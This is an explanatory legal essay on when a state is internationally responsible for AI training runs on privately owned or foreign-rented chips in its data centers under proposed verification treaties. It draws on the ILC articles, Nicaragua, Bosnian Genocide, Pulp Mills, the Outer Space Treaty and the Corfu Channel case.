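# State responsibility for AI computing used by private firms and foreign cloud customers

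## What would a state have to explain, and who controls the computers?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centers. These chips are bulky, expensive and use a lot of power, which makes them harder to hide than software, which is easy to copy. Researchers who want governments to supervise the riskiest AI work have therefore proposed international agreements built around the chips, though none is in force. Each state would report the large data centers on its territory and then show what their chips had been doing. State responsibility, the body of international law that decides when a state must answer for a breach of its obligations, would come into play if the report were false or if somebody used the chips for forbidden work. But states run few of these chips themselves. Private companies own most of them and rent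 many out, often to customers abroad.

Suppose a state declares one data center that draws ten megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate that with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit of computing power based on an Nvidia chip. According to them, satellites can still reliably find a building of this size, so the state gains little by hiding it. It is harder to see who decides what the chips do.

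A landlord may own the land and the building's shell. A colocation operator runs the building day to day and rents space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines. It has the keys to the halls, the customer contracts, the visitor log and the meter readings, but normally no password to any of the computers. The chips belong to someone else, perhaps a cloud company or a finance firm that bought them and leases them out, and that owner has the invoices and serial numbers. The cloud provider controls the machines remotely. It opens accounts, assigns chips to customers, and keeps billing records and usage logs, though how much can be learned about a customer's work from those logs is a separate technical question.

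A provider may sell capacity in bulk to a reseller, which sells it under its own name, so the customer is named only in the reseller's contract. That customer, the tenant, has the login credentials, code, training data and finished model, and often the encryption keys. The tenant may in turn be a subsidiary or a contractor working for a client. In that case, the tenant may be the only party with a record of the end user, the person or organization that ultimately benefits from the computing.

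Sometimes one company fills every role, as when an AI developer trains its own models on its own chips in its own building. The state then only has to question that firm. At another site of the same declared size, many companies in several countries may have to cooperate before anyone can establish what happened.

The state's own records mostly describe the site, its equipment and the local firm. A ministry or city hall has the building permit, the grid company has the connection agreement, customs has entries for the imported servers (which may name a distributor instead of the eventual owner), and the company register lists whoever set up the local firm. Electricity data add a little more. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a reasonably accurate energy reading can be converted into a rough estimate of how much computation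 a facility performed, though perhaps only precisely enough to expose large violations. None of these records identifies a workload, meaning a job that a customer ran.

### Declaring capacity and explaining its use

Declaring capacity means reporting that the chips exist, where they are and who owns them. Explaining their use means accounting for what the chips did. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) would have organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing declare both. The declaration of use would be far more sensitive because it would include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, and training and usage data, which together are most of what a thief would want from an AI company. Baker and colleagues concede that an adversary could use ownership data to pick military targets,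 but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

They then split verification into four claims: the declared uses took place as described, those uses complied with the rules, the known data centers did nothing else on a large scale, and there are no large hidden data centers. Only the last claim concerns finding the machines. Since a cheat would exploit the weakest check, even a perfect register of data centers would help little if nobody could account for the computing time used inside them.

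A state could account for its chip-hours without explaining every one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting. The data center keeps a register of what its chips do, and a verifier tests the register, for instance by rerunning some of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trust. The data center then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

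Most proposals focus on large training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. This is partly because a frontier run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, which makes it about the most conspicuous thing an AI company does. The amount of computation can also be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which gives negotiators a number to write into a treaty. But Scher and Thiergart call the size of a run "sometimes a proxy for risk". The most detailed treaty text so far limits computation because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, though its drafters would have preferred to limit those abilities directly.

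The focus on training leaves out inference, which means running an existing model to answer requests and can also be dangerous. It is much harder to check that a model already in service is doing nothing forbidden than to check that nobody is training a new one. Training is also becoming easier to spread across sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of several sites of 5,000 chips each carrying out one large run together, so they think an agreement may have to cover fairly small data centers. A state with many modest colocation buildings would then have to ask about many more tenants.

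### What the proposals would ask for

A 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues is mostly about how to detect a state that is trying to hide a data center or training run. It lists ten methods, including satellite images, customs and financial data, whistleblowers and inspections. It also describes ways to evade some of them. A shell company, for example, is the obvious way to evade financial monitoring. The paper discusses private ownership mainly as a way for a state to hide what it is doing.

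By 2025, proposals described in more detail what the parties themselves must hand over. The fullest text is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI wants to halt progress toward AI far more capable than humans, and the draft goes well beyond what a more modest transparency agreement would need, but its provisions on declarations are the best available picture of what a state might have to do.

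Each state would have 120 days to file a register of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, or around $500,000 worth of chips in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location, chip type, quantity, serial numbers where available, and the connections between chips. The state would update it at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead.

The state would have to report every training run above 10^22 FLOP before it began, whether the state itself or "any entity within its jurisdiction" was conducting it, and supply all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and the state would promise not to permit it. Continuous monitoring at the site could include workload declarations from the cluster's operator. If monitoring could not give enough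 assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

Under this scheme, private companies could keep their data centers. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger monitored building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this would be onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. But some owners who now control their own premises would become tenants in someone else's, which would lengthen the chain of parties the state has to follow.

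Two details in the text show that the drafters gave little thought to the rental market. First, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place or share a fast network, regardless of who owns them. Three unrelated customers who each keep one eight-chip server in the same colocation building would seem to form a reportable cluster of 24 chips without knowing it. Second, the article of definitions covers twenty terms but does not define the "operator" who must declare the workloads. The operator could be the colocation company, which has no access to that information, or the cloud provider, of which there may be several in one building.

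How complete an explanation has to be also depends on the threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, the ten-megawatt site would get there in about 28 hours, a third of one percent of its year. Even if a state accounted for 99% of that site's chip-hours over a year, the rest would be enough for three forbidden runs, or somewhat fewer because large clusters lose some efficiency. Baker and colleagues focus on larger runs, which use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips for two months is about the smallest run that fits this description. It would use some 3% of the site's yearly chip-hours, so an unexplained 1% would be tolerable, at least if no other site were adding to it.

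Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026, including the four described here. Seven would create some register of chip locations, and five would require reports on how the chips are used. Only two would require computing providers to identify their customers, as banks do under know-your-customer rules. The MIRI draft alone raises the idea of barring customers in states outside the agreement from renting chips, and its commentary mentions this only as a further step the parties could take. The comparison assesses technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

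None of these texts is binding. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated the sentence in the version published under the same title in conference proceedings the following July. Diplomacy since then has dealt with other subjects. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on the security of AI supply chains, which covers theft, smuggling and critical infrastructure, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In September, American and Chinese officials had discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that month that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed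 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No measure described in these reports obliges a state to list its data centers or account for their use.

### How much of the computing is private or rented

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate that the private share of the large AI clusters they tracked rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. A government that signed an agreement in 2019 could have explained a good part of its country's large AI computing by asking its own laboratories and universities, but now it would mostly have to ask companies.

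Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. The data centers that Epoch could identify individually house only about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total, though Epoch covered only large sites and a thorough search would find more. Still, it is evidently easier to learn who bought a chip, from sales figures and company reports, than to learn which building it is in, and neither fact identifies the customer renting it.

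Renting chips across borders is common enough that governments legislate about it. On 16 November 2026, the Straits Times reports, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese firms can rent computing power. In such cases the chips are in one country, the customer is in a second, and the chips' owner may be from a third. Malaysia and Singapore have already faced questions about who uses the chips on their soil. The MIRI draft would in principle let customers in non-member states keep renting chips in member states, on the grounds that monitors would be watching the chips.

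That ground holds only if the monitoring works, and until it does, the host state has three gaps. One is legal. A promise not to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do something plainly covers a local company, but it is much less clear that it covers a foreign tenant who bought the computing through a reseller and has never entered the country, or that the tenant's breach would also be the host state's.

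The next issue is what the provider or government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to assign blame for a violation: a cloud provider or host government should notice misuse on its own machines or territory sooner than an international inspector would, so a failure to report it could indicate complicity. This inference is fair for a provider that can see what its customers are doing, but harsh on a government that has only building permits and customs records, unless that government had a duty to find out more.

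A state that has honest answers from every company in the chain must still convince a rival that they are true. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of methods for doing this needed years of research before they could be used. Software that distinguishes training from other work by its outward traces does well when the cloud customer cooperates. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their jobs, and that its accuracy falls when a customer splits the training among several providers. A customer who split a training run among providers in three countries could leave each host state with an accurate but incomplete report that gave no sign of the run.

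## When is a state responsible for what a private company does?

Suppose a state has joined an agreement that caps the size of training runs, and a company renting chips at one of the state's declared data centers exceeds the cap. Another party could accuse the state on either of two grounds. The first is attribution, which means that the company's conduct legally counts as the state's own, so the state itself has exceeded the cap. The second is that the state did too little about the company. This usually depends on due diligence, the duty to take the steps a reasonable state would take to prevent or stop harmful private conduct. Proving attribution requires evidence linking the government to that particular run, while proving a lack of due diligence requires evidence of what the state's regulators did or failed to do.

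The basic text on state responsibility is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has treated the central ones on attribution as customary law, which binds states without their signing anything. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. A failure to act can count as conduct. The accuser need not show that the state meant harm or that anybody suffered damage, unless the obligation itself requires it. For example, a state that had promised to file a register of its chips and filed none would be in breach even if the chips had been used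 only for harmless work such as weather forecasting.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

International law does not hold a state responsible for everything its nationals, residents and companies do. The International Law Commission explains that this is partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organization and partly to respect the autonomy of people acting on their own account. The rule is old. In 1923 gunmen on Greek territory killed members of an international commission marking out the border between Greece and Albania. A panel of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to catch the criminals.

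Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including ministries, armies, courts, provinces and town councils, even when that conduct is commercial. If a defence ministry rented chips from a private cloud provider under an ordinary contract and trained a forbidden model on them, its state would be in breach. A federal government could not avoid responsibility for a province's conduct by arguing that its constitution leaves data centers to the provinces.

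Article 5 extends state responsibility to bodies outside the government that exercise public powers under national law, but only while they are exercising them. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with its own police. Its policing is an act of the state, but its ticket sales are not. A cloud company would fall under Article 5 if, for example, a law empowered it to inspect other firms' data centers or to allocate scarce chips among them. A law that obliged it to identify its customers would probably not be enough, since the Commission says the law must specifically confer public authority and calls the category narrow.

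Most disputes about private companies would arise under Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct in dispute. Courts have disagreed about how much control is required.

In *Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, the rebels it was supporting against Nicaragua's government. The United States had financed the contras heavily and helped plan their operations, and the Court found it responsible for that support. But the Court held that even general control over a highly dependent force would not make the United States responsible for the force's abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place.

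Thirteen years later, the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too demanding. In *Tadić* (1999), it required only "overall control" of an armed group, meaning that the state must not only finance and equip the group but also help plan and supervise its military operations. The Commission played down the conflict between the two rulings, pointing out that the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide whether a war was international, not whether a state was responsible.

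The International Court of Justice addressed this question in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007), where Bosnia accused Serbia of responsibility for the massacre of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica. The Court first found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not organs of Serbia, either officially or because they depended on it so completely that they were merely its instrument. It then found that Serbia had neither instructed them nor had effective control of the operation. The Court rejected overall control as a test because it would extend state responsibility too far beyond a state's own conduct. A tribunal hearing a dispute about an AI agreement would therefore probably start from effective control.

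### Four companies under the tests

A state is generally not responsible for a cloud company's conduct just because it owns the company. International law generally treats a company as separate from its owner, even when the owner is a state. The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs* likewise regards state ownership or general control as insufficient. In one case the Commission cites, a state-owned oil company had seized property, but the seizure was not the state's act because nobody proved that the state had used its shareholding to direct it. Tribunals have attributed a company's conduct to the state where there was evidence that the state had used its ownership to achieve a particular result. Many companies are state-owned. According to Baetens (2021), their share of the Fortune Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest firms, rose from 9% in 2005 to 23% in 2014, and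 China's central government owns more than 51,000 enterprises.

If a state-owned cloud company exceeded a training cap, the accuser would need something like a ministry's letter ordering the run or board minutes recording the government's instruction. Such documents are rarely disclosed, and the accuser's inspectors may have no right to ask for them.

A government may support a private developer as a national champion by giving it land, cheap electricity, loans and first claim on imported chips. *Nicaragua* weighs against attributing the developer's conduct to the state on this basis, because heavy subsidies and dependence did not suffice there. The support would not meet the *Tadić* test of overall control either, since that test requires more than money and equipment. If officials also sat on a committee that approved the developer's training plans each year, this might amount to overall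 control, but only if a court were willing to apply a test designed for armed groups to companies. Effective control would still require proof that the officials directed the particular training run. Minutes showing that they fixed the model's size would be much stronger evidence of this than minutes approving "a larger model next year", which would prove little.

A private firm working on a government contract is easier to tie to the state, because the contract is an instruction. The Berne Union notes that instructions can make any type of activity attributable, even if it is not governmental in character. If a ministry orders a model that can only be trained by exceeding the cap, the run is the state's act. If the ministry orders a translation model well below the cap and the contractor overshoots, the outcome is less certain. The Commission's general position is that a state giving lawful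 instructions does not assume the risk that the contractor will carry them out unlawfully. It suggests asking whether the unlawful act was really incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. A contractor that trained an oversized version of the model it was hired to build would be a borderline case. One that used spare hours to train a separate product for sale would clearly have gone beyond the job and been acting for itself.

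An ordinary commercial tenant acts on its own or its client's instructions, so the host state, where the machines are located, is not responsible for the tenant's conduct as such. If a foreign government secretly ordered a run, Article 8 could make it that government's act. But the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal held that attribution requires identifying "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". Someone who cannot trace a run past the reseller cannot attribute it to any government, so customer anonymity helps a government that wants to break the rules through a front company.

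Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct if it later acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the International Court of Justice held that this made the occupation an act of the state. Approval alone is generally not enough, so a minister who congratulated a company on a forbidden model would not have adopted the training run. Acknowledging that something happened is also not enough, so a government would not adopt a cloud customer's workload by listing it in its declaration. This should reassure states that are nervous about declaring private computing. However, a ministry makes the declaration, so the state is directly responsible for any falsehood in it.

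### When the state did too little

On the Commission's account, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy even before it endorsed the occupation. The militants were private persons, and their attack was not Iran's act. But Iran had a duty to protect the embassy, and its authorities took no adequate steps to prevent the seizure or end it. That failure was the conduct of Iranian officials, so it was attributable to Iran without proof that they controlled the militants. The same reasoning would let an accuser pursue a host state over a tenant the state had never heard of, if the state had a duty to do something about such tenants. Besson's *Due Diligence in International Law* (2023) also distinguishes responsibility for negligence from the attribution of private conduct.

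The usual statement of the due diligence standard comes from *Pulp Mills* (International Court of Justice, 2010), a case between Argentina and Uruguay. Uruguay had authorized a foreign company, Botnia, to build a mill on the river that forms their border, and Argentina complained of pollution and of Uruguay's failure to consult it. The Court said in paragraph 197 that due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and measures, enforce them with a certain level of vigilance, and exercise administrative control over public and private operators, for instance by monitoring them. For AI computing, a statute limiting training runs would satisfy the requirement for rules, but the state would also need inspectors to enforce it and some way to see what operators and cloud providers were doing.

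The International Court of Justice rejected Argentina's pollution claim against Uruguay, finding "no conclusive evidence" that Uruguay had lacked the required diligence (Cariboni 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*). Argentina had the burden of proof, but it could at least take samples from the river the two countries shared. A state that suspected a forbidden training run abroad would have no such access to the evidence.

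But Uruguay lost on procedure, because a 1975 treaty obliged it to inform the joint river commission about such projects before authorizing them, and it had not done so. The companies had given the commission some information, but the Court held that this could not substitute for Uruguay's own duty to inform. If an AI agreement obliged the state to file declarations, a cloud company's voluntary report to the inspectors would presumably not discharge that duty either. The Court added that a state that plans works which might affect the river has not been diligent unless it first assesses their environmental impact. The closest equivalent for a large data center would be for the state to check who will use it before licensing it.

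In *Bosnian Genocide*, the International Court of Justice considered both kinds of responsibility. It found that the massacre was not Serbia's act and that Serbia had not committed genocide, but had violated its obligation to prevent it (Palassis, 2017). By thirteen votes to two, the Court also found that Serbia had disobeyed its earlier orders because it "failed to take all measures within its power" to prevent the genocide (International Court of Justice, 2007).

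The duty to prevent genocide required Serbia to use all means reasonably available to it, and it demanded more of Serbia because Serbia had so much influence over the killers. Serbia could not escape responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed. However, the Court awarded Bosnia no financial compensation for this breach, because it could not say that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had acted. The Court also warned that it was interpreting the Genocide Convention, not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. An AI agreement could still include a similar duty, which would require its parties to use whatever influence they had over a cloud company, even if they had never given it an order.

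The most recent authority is the climate opinion that the International Court of Justice delivered on 23 July 2025 at the request of the UN General Assembly. The conduct at issue was lawful business by a great many private firms, which resembles rented computing more closely than a massacre does. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* reports that the Court kept the rule that private conduct is not attributable to the state, but held that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate that conduct with due diligence, including by failing to limit emissions from private actors under its jurisdiction. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) gives the same reading. On this view, an accuser could point to a gap in a state's regulation of a whole industry without showing that officials had ignored a particular offender.

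An advisory opinion is not directly enforceable, but a unanimous one carries weight. According to the American Society of International Law, this was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in almost 80 years. The Society also quotes the Court's finding that parties to the Paris climate agreement must act with due diligence in line with their "respective capabilities". Besson writes that the diligence required varies with the state's capacity, its knowledge, its control over the source of the harm, and the degree and severity of the risk. These factors can conflict. The danger of a forbidden model would call for great care, but a small country with many data centers and three qualified inspectors could argue that it had done all it could. If that argument succeeded, the country would have kept its promise even though the other parties still did not know how its chips had been used.

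### Why diligence needs a duty behind it

A state owes due diligence only in relation to a specific obligation. As the Commission writes, there is "no such thing as a breach of an international obligation in the abstract". The climate opinion could draw on specific obligations. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* highlights one of them, the customary law duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which the Court held that states owe to the international community as a whole.

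Unless a treaty forbids a private training run or requires a state to report it, neither the run nor the host state's indifference breaches international law by itself, even if the resulting model causes widespread alarm. General law might apply once the computing harms another country. If a cloud customer used rented chips to disable a hospital network abroad, the victim state could invoke existing duties, such as the one Albania breached in the *Corfu Channel* case (1949) by failing to warn ships of mines in its waters. An agreement meant to stop dangerous models from being built would need rules that apply before such harm occurs.

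A treaty would therefore have to supply the duty, and its wording would settle how much a state must prove. An obligation of result requires the state to achieve an outcome, while an obligation of conduct requires it to make proper efforts. In a case about what Austria owed to demonstrators whose opponents might disrupt them, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must take reasonable measures to let lawful demonstrations proceed but cannot guarantee that they will. This is an obligation of conduct.

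The MIRI draft treaty contains duties of both kinds. The duty to file a register of chip clusters looks like an obligation of result, so a state that honestly overlooked a cluster would seem to be in breach. The promise not to permit training above the limit is more ambiguous, because a government could argue that it cannot permit training it does not know about. That argument would be much harder to make if the government had promised to ensure that no such training takes place.

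The duty to explain how the chips were used could also require either a set result or only reasonable effort. A state that had to account for 99% of its declared chip-hours would be in breach once enough tenants refused to open their records, whereas a state that only had to take reasonable steps could comply even if a tenth of the computing remained unexplained.

The International Law Commission concludes that the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result may help to identify a breach but does not decide the matter. In *Colozza* (1985), about an Italian convicted in his absence, the European Court of Human Rights held that Italy owed him a result, a fair trial. It then examined what more Italy could have done for him, as it would for an obligation of conduct. Drafters of an AI agreement would do better to specify the steps they expect, such as inspections or customer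 records, than to rely on a tribunal to infer them from the agreement's choice of verb.

In either case, under Article 3, a state could not defend a breach by showing that its own law permitted or even required it. If a state promised to explain its computing but its trade-secrets law barred it from seeing the customers' records, the state would have to change the law or accept responsibility.

### Making the state answer for private activity directly

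States can agree to stricter rules than the general ones, and the Commission accepts that a state's specific undertaking or guarantee about private conduct displaces the ordinary limits on attribution. The best-known example is Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. As worded in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the article gives states "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. States must also ensure that these activities conform to the treaty, and private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

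Von der Dunk (2011), in *The Origins of Authorisation*, traces Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to a dispute between the superpowers in the 1950s and 1960s. The Soviet Union opposed any private activity in space, while the United States wanted to allow it. They compromised by letting companies into space and making governments responsible for what their companies did there. An AI agreement might need a similar bargain if its parties differ greatly in how closely they control their industries, since a government that closely directs its own developers is unlikely to accept that a rival government has no responsibility for its own.

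A clause like this for computing would make most of the argument so far unnecessary. The accuser would have to prove only that a run exceeded the limit and that the run was a national activity of the accused state. It would not need a ministry's letter ordering the run or proof that inspectors had been negligent.

The rest of the wording, starting with authorization, is less likely to suit computing. A government can license space launches one at a time because they are few and conspicuous, but computing jobs are numerous and hard to see. At the chip speed that the MIRI drafters assume, a ten-megawatt site would pass their approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes. A site that only trained models just above that threshold could need more than 80 approvals a day. A state could cope by licensing data centers and their largest customers instead, and requiring individual approval only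 for runs near the prohibited size, but it would then know little about the smaller jobs.

Continuing supervision would be harder still. Other governments can track a satellite from the ground, but they cannot observe a training run inside a rented hall, which even the colocation operator normally cannot see. It is also unclear what "continuing supervision" requires even in space. Montgomery (2018) writes in *US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity* that the phrase has confused both the US government and companies planning new kinds of business in space. The year before, she told Congress that Article VI did not require it to regulate new commercial activities. Jah reads the same words to mean that nobody may operate in space without authorization. Lawyers still disagree after half a century about whether a private activity needs a licence, so an AI agreement should define supervision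 by specifying which records the state must collect, how often it must inspect, and what it must do when a customer refuses.

Isnardi (2020) lists "national activities" and "non-governmental entities" among the ambiguous terms that let private actors in space avoid enforcement. The same problem would arise with computing. If a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm rented American-owned chips in Malaysia, each of the four governments could call the job another state's national activity. Other treaties specify which state is responsible. The law of the sea, for example, chooses the state whose flag a ship flies or the state that sponsors a seabed miner. For computing, the simplest choice would be the state where the chips are located, since it can send inspectors and cut off the power. An agreement could make that state responsible for every large run on its declared capacity, whoever the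 customer was.

Under strict responsibility, a state could be in breach because a tenant had deceived it, even if no reasonable regulator would have noticed. Some governments would refuse to sign on those terms, and a tribunal might be reluctant to rule against one that had plainly done its best. A compromise would keep strict responsibility for the largest and most conspicuous computing runs and require only due diligence for smaller ones. Customers could then bring a large run under the weaker rule by splitting it into smaller pieces or spreading it over several countries. Under either version, governments would probably pass the risk on by making logs and customer records a condition of a data center's licence and turning away foreign tenants whose records they could not check.

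## Can a state answer that it did not know?

A government accused of tolerating a forbidden training run may reply that it did not know what the data centre's customer was doing, and often this will be true. Ignorance is no defence if the state has an obligation of result, meaning that it must ensure the run does not happen. But if it has promised only to make reasonable efforts, or not to knowingly allow such a run, its responsibility depends largely on what it knew and should have known. Lawyers still start from the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), in which Albania denied knowing about mines in its own waters.

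### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north through the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The British navy had swept the channel in 1944 and checked it again in early 1945, and found no mines. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine off the Albanian town of Saranda. The *Volage* took her in tow and struck another. Britain put the toll at 44 dead and 42 injured. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines of a German type in the same channel. Albania accepted in court that somebody had laid them recently, but denied any involvement.

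Britain claimed that Albania had laid the mines itself but hardly argued the point, since Albania had no navy. Its main argument was that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance. A former Yugoslav officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the ships, and Britain pointed out that Albania and Yugoslavia were close allies. The Court found this insufficient (pages 16 and 17). Nobody had proved that Yugoslavia owned mines of this type, and a treaty of friendship between the two countries did not show that they had committed a crime together. The Court never established who laid the mines.

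Britain won on a further argument, that no one could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. The Court set out its approach on page 18. A state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that the state knew, or ought to have known, of an unlawful act there or of who committed it. Nor does control alone make the state presumptively responsible or shift the burden of proof onto it. However, other states may call on it to explain what happened, and it cannot evade the request by replying that it does not know. Up to a certain point, it may have to give details of how it used its means of information and inquiry.

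Control also affects how a victim may prove its case. Because a state exclusively controls its territory, the victim often cannot obtain direct proof, so the Court allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

The International Court of Justice thought that two sets of facts met this standard (pages 18 to 22). One was Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the strait closely since May 1946, when its shore guns fired towards two British cruisers, and it insisted that foreign ships ask permission to pass. Just before the explosions, its look-outs had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British sweep, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but not about the mines, although laying mines in its waters without its consent was a serious violation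 of its sovereignty. It also did not investigate the explosions, whereas Greece immediately appointed a commission of inquiry.

The other set of facts concerned what the look-outs could see or hear. The minelayers would have needed two to two and a half hours, and must have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. The Court sent experts to Saranda, and on a moonless night in January 1949 they tested a blacked-out 27-metre motor ship off a look-out post. Observers heard the engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 670. The experts concluded that coastguards keeping a normal look-out must have noticed the minelaying.

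The Court therefore held (p. 22) that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania then had a duty to warn shipping, partly because every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. Even if the mines had been laid the night before the explosions, there would still have been time to warn the British ships, but nobody did so after a look-out reported them at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion.

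The vote was eleven to five, according to *International Court of Justice* (1949), a summary in the journal *International Organization*. Winiarski, one of the five, argued in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Winiarski* that the coastal watch was too poor to support the inference. The commander was away, his stand-in did not seem particularly efficient, and the watch was even weaker at night. He added that even if local officials had known, it would be difficult to show that they could have told their government and stopped the ships in time.

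### The same reasoning at a data center

Suppose that members of an AI agreement suspect a foreign tenant of training a forbidden model at a declared ten-megawatt site, and the host state says that it did not know. The host state knew about the chips, because it had declared them, but under the *Corfu Channel* judgment this would not prove that it knew about the run. A close alliance with the tenant's home state would not prove it either. Failing to report the run could count against the host state, because the Court treated Albania's silence about the mines, even after the British sweep, as one indication that Albania had known of them. The Court weighed that silence together with the other facts, and treated it as evidence of knowledge, not of collusion.

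The host state would still owe an explanation. It might have to say whether it had asked the colocation operator for the tenant's contract and the visitor log, obtained the meter readings for the spring, and demanded the cloud provider's billing records and the reseller's customer list. If anyone refused, it could say who and on what grounds. It is unclear how far this duty extends, because the Court said only that it applies "up to a certain point". The Court also referred to the means at the state's disposal, so a government with no legal power to demand billing records could truthfully answer that it had used every means it had.

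If the state's explanation was poor, the accuser could rely on inference to show that the state knew. Some of the evidence would resemble the evidence against Albania. A ministry that approved every large tenant or stationed officials at the site would be in much the same position as Albania with its look-outs along the coast. A government that protested only about the espionage that had exposed the run, and refused to investigate the run itself, would be acting as Albania did after the minesweeping.

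A state that hacked into a data center to gather evidence might win its case but violate international law itself. When Britain swept the Corfu Channel for mines against Albania's wishes, the Court held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty but still relied on the evidence it produced.

The test with the blacked-out ship would be much harder to reproduce for AI computing. Inspectors could run a training job of the alleged size on the same chips and check whether the information officials normally receive would have revealed it. Electricity data alone probably would not, because other heavy work also keeps chips busy for days. The Court could infer knowledge because a look-out who saw a ship laying mines would understand what he saw, whereas officials with a meter reading would know only that the site was using a lot of power.

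In the Corfu Channel case, Britain had to rely on inference because Albania controlled the place where the evidence was. With rented computing, the best records may be in the accuser's own country, for instance if the United States made an accusation involving chips owned by an American cloud provider. A tribunal might then ask why the accuser had not obtained those records at home before relying on inference.

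The other difference is time. Albania had almost two hours to send a warning. A training run at a ten-megawatt site could pass the limit in the MIRI draft treaty in little more than a day, and a ministry that received monthly meter readings might not learn of the run until weeks after it ended. The ministry could not then be blamed for knowingly failing to stop it, though it could still investigate and warn the other parties that the model existed. A run that lasted several months would give the ministry a real chance to act.

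The *Corfu Channel* judgment also gives governments an awkward incentive to know less. Albania lost largely because it had watched its waters so closely, and on Winiarski's view a poorer watch would have counted in its favour. A government that drew only this lesson from the case would learn as little as possible about its data centers.

### What a state ought to have known

Constructive knowledge, by which the law treats a state as knowing what it ought to have known, is meant to remove that incentive. According to Roma Tre University's *Due Diligence Obligations of States Cooperating in Migration Management* (2025), a report by a law school clinic, an accuser who claims that one state helped another to break the law must prove that the helper actually knew of the wrongful act. An accuser who claims a lack of due diligence need only prove that the state knew or ought to have known of the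 risk. If a foreign ministry had secretly ordered the forbidden run, the host state would be responsible for assisting it only if host officials had known, but it could be responsible for a lack of diligence if they had missed obvious signs.

*Corfu Channel* gives limited support to the idea that a state can be responsible for harm it should have known about. The Court found that Albania did know about the mines in its waters, and the duty the Court stated was not to knowingly allow harmful acts. It mentioned what a state "ought to have known" only to say that control of territory does not prove it. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the Court went further and held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk, but that ruling concerned only the Genocide Convention.

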